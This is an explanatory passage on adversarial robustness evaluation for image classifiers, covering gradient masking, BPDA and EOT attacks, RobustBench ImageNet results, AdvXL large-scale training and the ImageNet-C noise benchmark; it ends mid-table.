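A model can survive an attack merely because the attack missed an adversarial example that exists. A common cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't help the attacker find one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks that kept to the original threat models defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

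Some developers mask gradients on purpose, but masking is often a side effect of a design they chose for another reason.

### Saturated softmax outputs

Multiplying every logit by 100 can make a cross-entropy attack fail, even though it changes no predictions and so doesn't change robust accuracy. The table shows how this happens for the golden retriever from the first section, with a factor of 10 for comparison. The last two rows give p_y − 1 and p_i, the weights of the two leading classes in the cross-entropy gradient.

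| | Original logits | Multiplied by 10 | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden retriever logit (true label) | 9.0 | 90 | 900 |
| Labrador logit | 7.5 | 75 | 750 |
| Margin | 1.5 | 15 | 150 |
| True-label confidence | 69.0% | 99.99997% | 100% after rounding |
| Cross-entropy | 0.37 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 after rounding |
| Weight of golden retriever | −0.31 | −3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 after rounding |
| Weight of Labrador | +0.15 | +3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 after rounding |

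A factor of 10 makes the gradient up to a million times smaller, but PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it still takes full-sized steps. At a factor of 100, the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero, so extra steps do not help.

The attack freezes once the scaled margin is above about 104, because the runner-up's probability then rounds to zero in the usual 32-bit format, whose smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. With a factor of 100, this happens on images whose original margin was above 1.04, and the attack may still work on the rest. The attack starts to fail partially at a scaled margin of about 17, where the true label's probability rounds to exactly 1. It then still raises the other classes' scores but no longer lowers the true label's score.

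The attacker can avoid this by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the loss, or by using the CW or DLR loss, neither of which uses softmax.

### Steps with no useful derivative

Some defences process the image so that the attacker has no gradient to follow. If a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression has a similar effect.

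Athalye and colleagues get round such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose the defence first applies a processing step g to the image and then passes the result to an ordinary network f. The attack runs the forward pass through the real g. On the backward pass it treats g as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives

gradient of f(g(x)) ≈ gradient of f, computed at the point g(x).

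This works when g(x) is close to x, which is usually true because the processed picture has to remain recognisable. For a step inside the network, the attacker substitutes a similar smooth function, but only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it on the forward pass, the attacks became many times weaker or failed. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

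One of the two ImageNet defences in their study transformed each picture before classifying it, for example by rebuilding it from small patches of unaltered images. Its developers had reported more than 60% top-1 accuracy for the strongest versions. On 1,000 random images, a targeted attack that used BPDA reduced the accuracy of the strongest version to 0%, and the model chose the attacker's label every time. The budget was the smallest that the developers had considered. (Athalye and colleagues give it as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 in their text and 0.005 in their summary of results.)

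Very long computations can also spoil a gradient, because it may shrink towards zero or grow out of control as it passes back through them. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10, used an image generator to "purify" each picture before classification. The paper described an attack through the whole process as impractical and reported 46% accuracy at ℓ∞ 0.031, but BPDA reduced this to 9%.

The same problem has affected a recent leaderboard. MeanSparse (2024) adds a thresholding step to a network that has already had adversarial training. When one of the network's internal values is close to its average, the step replaces it with the average. If the average is 0.40 and the threshold is 0.10, every value from 0.30 to 0.50 becomes 0.40. At 0.45 the derivative is zero, so the gradient doesn't direct an attacker to push the value further. If the attacker pushes it to 0.51 anyway, it passes through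 unchanged and the perturbation takes effect. BPDA ignores the threshold on the backward pass, so the attack keeps pushing.

RobustBench now lists two accuracies for these models, one from AutoAttack and a lower one from Auto-PGD with BPDA. All figures below use an ℓ∞ perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Image set and base network | Base network | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
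| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the score fell below that of the network without MeanSparse, so there is no longer evidence of an improvement. MeanSparse may not have made the networks less robust, though, because every score is an upper bound and the bounds come from different attacks.

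With MeanSparse, the reported accuracy under AutoAttack also rose on ImageNet, from 59.56% to 59.64%, a difference of four images out of the leaderboard's 5,000. A correction one tenth as large as the smallest one in the table would erase this gain, so the AutoAttack scores alone do not establish that MeanSparse helps on ImageNet.

### Randomness

A model that makes random choices while classifying gives a different gradient each time. An attack that computes one gradient per step may find a perturbation that works for one set of random choices and fails for the next.

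The solution is to average. If t is the model's random transformation of the image, the attacker estimates the gradient of the average loss from k random draws:

∇ E[L(t(x))] = E[∇L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × (∇L(t_1(x)) + … + ∇L(t_k(x))).

This technique is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If the average gradient for some pixel value is +0.2, and single draws scatter around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single draw has the correct sign only 58% of the time. The average of 25 draws has the correct sign 84% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98% of the time. Averaging k draws takes k times as much computation per step.

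The other ImageNet defence that Athalye and colleagues studied resized each image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations. Its developers had attacked it using a small fixed group of combinations, and their strongest attack left 32.8% top-1 accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as "computationally impossible", but an attacker can draw a fresh sample of combinations at each step instead of trying them all. Athalye and colleagues did this with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0.0% with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.031, counting an image as misclassified only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten.

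### Loss surfaces that mislead a short attack

A model that isn't robust can survive an attack of only a few steps, even if its gradients are correct and nonzero everywhere. Developers can cause this by accident when they train a model against a weak attack, because the model may learn to make that attack fail without becoming robust.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports an extreme case. An Inception v3 network trained on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet images and images altered by FGSM, the one-step attack, was more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. Kurakin et al. called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and one step produces such a regular pattern that the network can learn to infer the label from it.

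The table gives their results on the 50,000 validation images, with top-1 accuracy first and top-5 accuracy second. The second and third rows are for networks trained against a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, so the attack does not use the true label. The many-step version takes 5 steps at 4/255, 10 at 8/255 and 20 at 16/255.

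| Training attack | Test attack | Unaltered | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% / 93.2% | 87.6% / 96.4% | 88.7% / 96.9% | 87.0% / 96.4% |
| One step, least likely class | The same | 77.3% / 93.7% | 73.1% / 91.1% | 73.4% / 91.0% | 72.0% / 90.3% |
| One step, least likely class | Many steps, least likely class | 77.4% / 93.9% | 7.5% / 21.3% | 3.0% / 9.4% | 1.5% / 5.5% |

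The FGSM result doesn't measure robustness, because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. If the attacker had also been allowed to leave the image unaltered, the score could not have risen above the clean accuracy of 76.6%.

The second row is more misleading because its figures look plausible. With a top-1 accuracy of 73.4% at 8/255, the network appears to have lost only about four points to the one-step attack. A ten-step attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained the same way to 3.0%, little better than the 1.8% of a network without adversarial training. Top-5 accuracy was just as misleading, at 91.0% after one step and 9.4% after ten.

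**Adversarial logit pairing.** Ten steps can also be too few. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its attacked copy, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

λ × the average squared distance between the logits of x and the logits of x + δ.

A larger λ gives the difference more weight. They reported 27.9% top-1 and 55.4% top-5 accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, compared with 3.9% and 10.3% for their version of adversarial training without the penalty. Each figure was the lowest accuracy across eight kinds of targeted white-box attack, with ℓ∞ budgets up to 16/255 and at most ten steps of at most 2/255. Ten such steps can move a pixel value by at most 20/255 in total, but the permitted range is 32/255 wide.

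Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps at ℓ∞ 16/255 on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing. With random target classes, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.6%. An untargeted attack reduced top-1 accuracy to 0.1%. Plots showed that the loss around test images was bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the attack needed more steps to succeed. Needing more steps does not make a model more robust if robustness is defined only by whether a harmful perturbation exists.

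Engstrom and colleagues tested the networks that the developers had released. The developers accepted the result but said the published figures came from other, unreleased networks, so the 0.6% is not a direct re-measurement of the 27.9%. The result still shows that the released networks were not robust and that a ten-step attack is not enough to test this kind of training.

The two groups also disagreed about whether targeted attacks are enough to evaluate a defence. Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks, following advice from Athalye and colleagues that confusing two similar dog breeds is not a meaningful failure on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice is for people demonstrating a strong attack. Robustness to random targets is a weaker claim than robustness to any misclassification, so developers of a defence need to report untargeted attacks as well.

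**Feature denoising.** *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) provided a more convincing evaluation the same year, reporting top-1 accuracy at several attack lengths. The networks contain added blocks, which smooth internal values by averaging across positions in the image. The blocks are differentiable, so an attacker can compute gradients through them. The networks were adversarially trained with 30-step PGD and tested on all 50,000 validation images, with random target classes at ℓ∞ 16/255.

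| Network | Unaltered | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | – | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |
| The same, without one layer in each block | – | 52.1% | 36.8% | – |
| ResNeXt-101 with denoising | – | 56.0% | 40.4% | – |

The main denoising network's accuracy fell by 10.2 points when the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, and by only 2.9 more over the next 1,900. Its advantage over the plain ResNet-152 was about the same after 10 steps (3.2 points) as after 2,000 (3.4 points). These networks did not collapse as the logit-pairing networks had. Even so, the denoising network's 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 steps is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, and probably a loose one, because the attack targeted only one random class for each image.

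A short attack can rank two models in the wrong order. After 10 attack steps, the ResNeXt-101 network was slightly ahead of the ResNet-152 with denoising, but after 100 steps it was five points behind. A short attack can also understate the difference between models. Removing one layer from each block lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when measured after 10 steps and by 8.7 points after 100.

The plain ResNet-152, trained adversarially but without denoising, kept 52.5% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network of Kannan and colleagues kept only 3.9% after at most ten attack steps. The network designs differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that the lower accuracy was due more to how Kannan and colleagues carried out adversarial training than to the method itself.

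### Checks that can expose a weak attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds misclassifications where gradient attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

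Testers can look for these signs, and for the failures described above, with a few extra experiments.

**Accuracy against step count.** The tester runs the attack with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and keeps increasing the number until accuracy stops falling. This detects attacks that stop too early, as with logit pairing, but not a gradient that is zero from the start. On the model with logits multiplied by 100, accuracy would be almost the same after 10 steps as after 10,000, and the flat curve would look like evidence of robustness.

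With a budget as large as ℓ∞ 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same middle grey. A deterministic model must give these identical images the same label, which is correct for only 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 0.1%. If accuracy under an attack is much higher than that, the attack is too weak.

Comparing results at different budgets can also reveal a weak attack, because robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Kurakin and colleagues found that a one-step attack left an ordinary Inception v3 with 27.2% accuracy at 8/255 and 29.5% at 16/255. The 29.5% must therefore overestimate robust accuracy at 16/255, and a 20-step attack at that budget left only 0.7%.

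An attack can pass this test and still fail at the smaller budget being evaluated. With MeanSparse, for example, a very large perturbation could push many internal values past the threshold without using the gradient, whereas a small one needs the right direction.

If a black-box attack, which doesn't use the model's gradients, lowers accuracy more than a white-box attack, the white-box attack is too weak. This happened in the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding, a CIFAR-10 defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones. At ℓ∞ 0.031, their white-box attack left 80% accuracy, but images made to fool a different network left only 67%. Athalye and colleagues later used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% of a similar network that had adversarial training without the encoding.

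Square Attack and random sampling serve the same purpose, but they are weak tests on ImageNet. On the robust ℓ∞ model in the previous section, Square Attack left accuracy 19 points higher than AutoAttack did. A gradient attack could have fallen well short of AutoAttack on that model and still have lowered accuracy more than Square Attack did.

Averaging gradients over several random draws helps an attack only when the model makes random choices. The tester raises the number of draws per step until accuracy stops falling. If accuracy falls as draws are added, noise had weakened the earlier attack. If the random step is also non-differentiable, the attack needs BPDA as well. The result also depends on how many wrong answers count as a misclassification, so the report has to state that number.

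**Adaptive attacks.** The most demanding check is an attack designed for the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. A standard test cannot replace it. AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of the three MeanSparse models by 2.2 to 3.1 points, even though it includes Square Attack. Another CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench added a component based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 was 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but fell to 64.20% when the test also used images made to fool the original network.

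RobustBench treats adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack and invites researchers to submit them, especially when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness. The leaderboard then ranks each model by its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

When a test uses several attacks, an image should count as correct only if it survives all of them, as in AutoAttack. Xie, Wu and colleagues applied this rule to the winning defence of a 2017 competition, using black-box attacks by five other entrants at ℓ∞ 32/255. The defence classified 13.4% of ImageNet validation images correctly against three of the attackers and 0.04% against all five. Averaging its accuracy over the five attackers would have hidden most of that drop.

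A model can pass all of these checks and still not be robust. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of the signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that passing the checklist is not enough to show this, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. A failed adaptive attack does not prove robustness either, because a more skilful attacker might succeed.

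Only a certificate can show that no better attack exists. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network that is proven to classify 32.24% of test images correctly at ℓ∞ 8/255, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. A stronger attack could therefore lower that accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%.

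## How accurate are the most robust ImageNet models under attack?

In July 2026, the highest ImageNet score on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust models, was 62.12%. This is top-1 accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, with ℓ∞ perturbations of at most 4/255. A larger network trained on more than a billion captioned web images reportedly scored 71.0% on the same test, but the leaderboard does not appear to list it.

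### The RobustBench test

RobustBench runs the four attacks on its fixed set of 5,000 validation images, trying each attack only on images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Croce and colleagues, who set up the leaderboard, test the submitted models themselves instead of relying on the developers' figures. They leave out certified accuracy because proven lower bounds are often far below a model's true robustness, especially when the model was not trained for certification.

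A model has to meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the image must generally be nonzero. This excludes models that round pixel values to a few levels.
- It must always give the same output for the same image. This excludes models that make random choices, including those that take a majority vote over noisy copies of the picture.
- It must not run an optimisation loop each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

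Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these conditions often hinder standard attacks without making the model much more robust, and that testing each one requires a custom attack. They concede that the conditions could discourage research on such defences, and plan to relax them if a reliable standard test appears. Developers must also publish a paper and share the model's weights with RobustBench, which marks entries without weights as unverified and may remove them later.

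A model can meet the conditions and still appear more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 model that met them had a reported accuracy of 52.4% at ℓ∞ 8/255. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack, the gradient-free component of AutoAttack, reduced it to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

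AutoAttack is partly random, but the randomness hardly affects the score. Croce and colleagues tested a robust ResNet-18 on ImageNet four times with different random seeds. Its accuracy averaged 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points, which is less than one image in 5,000.

### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard had six ImageNet entries for ℓ∞ attacks in 2021. Bunzel counted 30 in July 2026, the newest from 2024. Their mean clean accuracy was 73.12% and their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.69%, so the attacks removed 36% of the correct answers. The leader, a MeanSparse version of the Swin-L network, had 78.80% and 62.12%, a loss of 21%. (One of Bunzel's figure captions puts the top of the range at 64%, which conflicts with the leader's score.)

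The leader's advantage may not be real. Its developers took a robust Swin-L and added MeanSparse, the thresholding step described in the previous section. The original Swin-L scores 59.6% in the same test, so the apparent gain is 2.5 points. A correction as large as those for the three CIFAR models (2.2 to 3.1 points) would erase most or all of it. (The gain of 0.08 points mentioned in the previous section must belong to a different MeanSparse model, since its score was 59.64%.)

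Reznik and colleagues report results for 21 robust models, nine of which are shown in the table, on a different sample of 1,000 validation images from a robustness benchmark called ARES. "ARES" marks networks trained by the benchmark's developers, "ConvStem" marks networks with a modified first stage, and "MIMIR" is another training method. All attacks use an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255.

| Model | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | Difference between attacks |
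|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ARES | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 |
| Swin-L, MIMIR | 79.0% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 3.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ConvStem | 78.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ARES | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T, ConvStem | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% | 5.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ARES | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 |
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 (2024) | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 |
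| ResNet-101, ARES | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 |

Across all 21 models, accuracy averaged 2.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The difference ranged from 1.1 to 6.0 points, so subtracting a constant from a PGD score does not give a reliable estimate of the AutoAttack score. The model rankings under the two attacks were nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.994 among the 17 models that Reznik and colleagues did not use to generate pictures. The order of close pairs can still differ, as it does for the two Swin-L networks at the top of the table.

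### Training on a billion images

The 71.0% result comes from AdvXL, a method for large-scale adversarial training that Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it requires attacking each image before the network learns from it. Earlier groups had mostly used the 1.28 million ImageNet training images and networks of up to about 200 million parameters.

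AdvXL reduces computation by splitting training into two stages. In the long first stage, the network trains on images shrunk to 112 or 84 pixels a side, with one or two PGD steps per image. In the short second stage, it trains on full-sized images with three steps. For one network, shrinking the images to 112 pixels in the first stage cut that stage's computation by 75%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy under attack by 2.0 points.

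Web images usually have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each attacked image to its caption. A separate, fixed text network turns the caption into numbers.

Wang and colleagues trained larger networks on more data for longer. The table gives their accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at ℓ∞ 4/255. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are increasingly large versions of the same transformer design.

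| Network | Training images | Clean | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1k (1.28 million) | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1k | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1k | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | Also ImageNet-21k (13 million), longer training | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H/14 | Also ImageNet-21k, longer training | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | Also LAION-400M (400 million) | 80.5% | 62.2% |
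| ViT-H/14 | Also DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points when both were trained on ImageNet-1k, but by 2.2 points when both were also trained on ImageNet-21k. Larger networks therefore seem to need more images to become more robust. More varied images also raised ViT-L's accuracy under attack, from 54.7% to 56.1%, without longer training. The last two rows each combine several changes, so they don't show how much each change contributed.

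The largest network, a ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images. The reported gain of 11.4 points is over the ARES Swin-L, which reached 59.6%. The gain over the MeanSparse version, which reached 62.12%, is 8.9 points. Training the ViT-g/14 took about 12 times as much computation as training the Swin-L.

RobustBench probably does not list this model, so the 71.0% figure comes only from the developers' own test. Bunzel set out to include every adversarially trained model in the RobustBench catalogue, and none of his ImageNet entries scores above 62.12%. The model is also missing from the 24 top-ranked entries that Reznik and colleagues took from the leaderboard in February 2025.

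### Why two scores may not be comparable

**The image sample.** A score on 1,000 or 5,000 images is an estimate, because a different random sample would give a slightly different result. If a model's accuracy is p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.62, this gives ±3.0 points with 1,000 images, ±1.3 points with 5,000, and ±0.4 points with all 50,000 validation images.

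Four models have AutoAttack scores on both samples. Wang and colleagues report the scores on the 5,000 images, and Reznik and colleagues report the scores on the 1,000 images.

| Model | Clean, 5,000 images | Clean, 1,000 images | AutoAttack, 5,000 images | AutoAttack, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L, ARES | 78.9% | 79.7% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ARES | 78.0% | 78.8% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
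| ConvNeXt-L, ConvStem | 77.0% | 78.1% | 57.7% | 60.5% |
| RobArch-L | 73.5% | 74.6% | 48.9% | 49.6% |

All four score higher on the 1,000 images, with and without an attack, so that sample is probably a little easier. The two ConvNeXt-L networks also swap places in the ranking. On the same 5,000 images, the Swin-L scores 2.5 points higher with MeanSparse than without it. Comparing scores across the samples would make MeanSparse look slightly harmful, because the Swin-L scores 62.3% without it on the 1,000 images and 62.12% with it on the 5,000.

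When two models are tested on the same images, an easy sample tends to raise both scores, so their difference is more certain than the separate intervals suggest. The difference depends only on the images that exactly one model classifies correctly. If there are 500 such images among 5,000 and the models have similar scores, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1.96 × √500/5,000, or ±0.9 points. Two independent samples of 5,000 images would give ±1.9. A paper has to report how many images only one model classifies correctly, because that number can't be calculated from the accuracies alone.

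**Resolution.** Wang and colleagues list the ConvStem ConvNeXt-L with 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack on 224×224 images and 59.4% on 320×320 images. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2, its accuracy rises much more, from 47.0% to 56.2%. The larger image has about twice as many pixel values, so an ℓ2 change of 2 spread evenly moves each value by 0.9/255 instead of 1.3/255, while the ℓ∞ limit for each value stays the same. The last training stage of the largest AdvXL network used 336-pixel images, so higher resolution may account for a small part of its lead.

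**Training data.** According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 leaderboard models used no additional training data, whereas AdvXL's largest network had access to about 1,000 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains. Its score shows the effect of scale, not that AdvXL works better than other methods on the same data. AdvXL's ViT-B/16, trained only on ImageNet-1k, kept 52.5% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, and the ARES ViT-B/16 kept 52.2% under 100 steps. The attacks and image samples differ, but these figures don't suggest that AdvXL has a large advantage when the training data is the same.

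Accuracy under attack depends on the attack budget, so scores at different budgets cannot be compared. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, a robust Swin-L was 29.48% accurate under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255, about half the accuracy of networks of this design at 4/255. CIFAR-10 leaderboard scores cannot be compared with ImageNet scores either, because they are measured at 8/255 on smaller images with only ten classes.

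### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust models usually classify unaltered images less accurately than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 30 ImageNet models with three references.

| Reference | Accuracy of the reference | Mean difference for the robust models |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 83.12% (median) | −8.52 points |
| Median ordinary model | 82.60% | −9.48 points |
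| Best ordinary model | 91.00% | −17.88 points |

The same-architecture comparison best shows how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best ordinary model also has a different design. The robust models' accuracy differed from that of their ordinary counterparts by −20.51 to +0.39 points, and only one robust model was more accurate.

Even this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections, which may use different training recipes and image processing. For some architectures, he also chose the original weights over newer ones trained with an improved recipe, so the loss of accuracy from adversarial training may be larger relative to current ordinary training.

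The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has narrowed over time. Leaderboard models from 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.56%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time. For models from 2024, the mean was 77.35% and the gap was 13.7 points. AdvXL's largest network, at 83.9%, is more accurate than the median ordinary model in Bunzel's list. Its robustness may still have reduced its clean accuracy, because an ordinary network trained on the same billion images would probably also have improved.

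Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on clean images depends on how often someone attacks the system. Suppose an ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image. A robust model classifies 46.69% of them correctly, the leaderboard average, but is 8.52 points less accurate on clean images, the average drop between models with the same architecture. The robust model then makes fewer mistakes overall if attackers alter more than 8.52/(8.52 + 46.69), or about 15%, of the images. The threshold would be lower if mistakes caused by attackers do more harm than ordinary ones.

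### Is RobustBench a suitable benchmark?

Lorenz and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, doubt that the leaderboard is a good guide to robustness in practice. They argue that AutoAttack's changes to CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ 8/255 are unrealistically strong. Simple detectors recognised the attacked images almost perfectly, and so could human observers, according to the 2024 revision. Other attacks had similar success rates and were much harder to detect. Lorenz and colleagues also argue that results on small images do not carry over to larger ones, because gradient-based attacks appear to become even easier to detect as resolution increases.

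Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, acknowledge the concern about detection but defend RobustBench as widely recognised, challenging and frequently updated. Those are reasons to use it for comparing training methods, but they don't resolve the concern about detection, and the last is weaker now that the newest entry dates from 2024.

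The score measures whether the classifier labels attacked images correctly, so a misclassified image counts as an error even if a detector would flag it. Croce and colleagues use budgets small enough that the true label should stay the same, but the changes may still be visible. AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, so a detector that catches its images might still fail against an attacker who knows about the detector and searches for images that fool both it and the classifier.

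The objection is stronger when someone treats the leaderboard as a measure of practical security. Croce and colleagues themselves write that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They describe small ℓ∞ changes as a realistic threat when an attacker can submit an image file directly.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how to design well-behaved image classifiers, gives this criticism as one reason for using FGSM and PGD in its main tests. The other is that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little room to compare them. Scores vary more under weaker attacks, but much of that variation may reflect how hard the models are to attack with a particular method. Two of the study's training set-ups improved robustness under FGSM and PGD but not under AutoAttack, although the differences were not statistically significant.

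### Agreement with human judgments

Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks categorise images differently from people. For each picture, they picked two of their four networks and two of eight classes, such as golden retriever and lion. A search program then adjusted the input of an image generator until one network confidently classified the picture as "golden retriever" and the other as "lion". The search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. They made three pictures for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs. Ten people labelled each picture and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

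The four networks' average agreement with people on these pictures had to be about 50%, because the two networks in each pair gave opposite answers and each human choice matched exactly one of them. No network did clearly better than the others, although one could have. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9% agreement on its own pictures.

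Ambiguous pictures do not explain the result. When all ten people chose the same label, the four networks chose that label only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people rated their choice as certain, the networks matched 48.0% to 52.6% of those choices, while the majority vote of other people matched at least 92.6%.

Networks also disagreed with people on pictures made to target other networks, which is evidence of a more general mismatch. Each of the four networks matched 64.6% to 72.0% of human choices on pictures made with the other three. Another 17 leaderboard models matched 60.7% to 73.2% on the full set, compared with at least 85.9% for the majority vote of other people.

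Among those 17 models, neither clean accuracy nor accuracy under PGD reliably predicted agreement with people. With so few models, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been distinguishable from chance, so a modest relationship remains possible. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only near natural photographs and leaves the category boundaries elsewhere largely undetermined. They therefore do not expect higher RobustBench scores alone to bring models closer to human judgments.

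## What does accuracy under random noise say about adversarial robustness?

If a network misclassifies many noisy copies of an image, there is usually an adversarial example close to that image. But a network can classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly and still misclassify the image after a deliberately chosen change more than a hundred times smaller than the noise.

### Gaussian, shot and impulse noise

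Robustness tests on ImageNet commonly use three kinds of random noise.

- **Gaussian noise** adds an independent random number to every pixel value. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Photographs taken in low light contain noise of this kind.
- **Shot noise**, also called Poisson noise, occurs because light arrives as separate photons. If a camera sensor receives 16 photons on average at some point, the actual count typically varies by √16 = 4. At 64 photons it varies by 8, so bright areas have larger errors than dark ones.
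- **Impulse noise** sets a random share of the pixel values to the minimum or maximum and leaves the rest unchanged. Bit errors can cause it.

The standard test set for such noise is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images: these three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather and lighting effects, and four digital distortions such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the validation set. For Gaussian noise, the severities are σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, according to *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020).

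Every network is tested on the same corruptions, and nobody searches for the version that causes the most errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network performs on corruptions that were not in its training data.

### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network. If E_s,c is the top-1 error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

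CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + … + E_5,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

A made-up example with only two corruptions shows the calculation.

| Top-1 error at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
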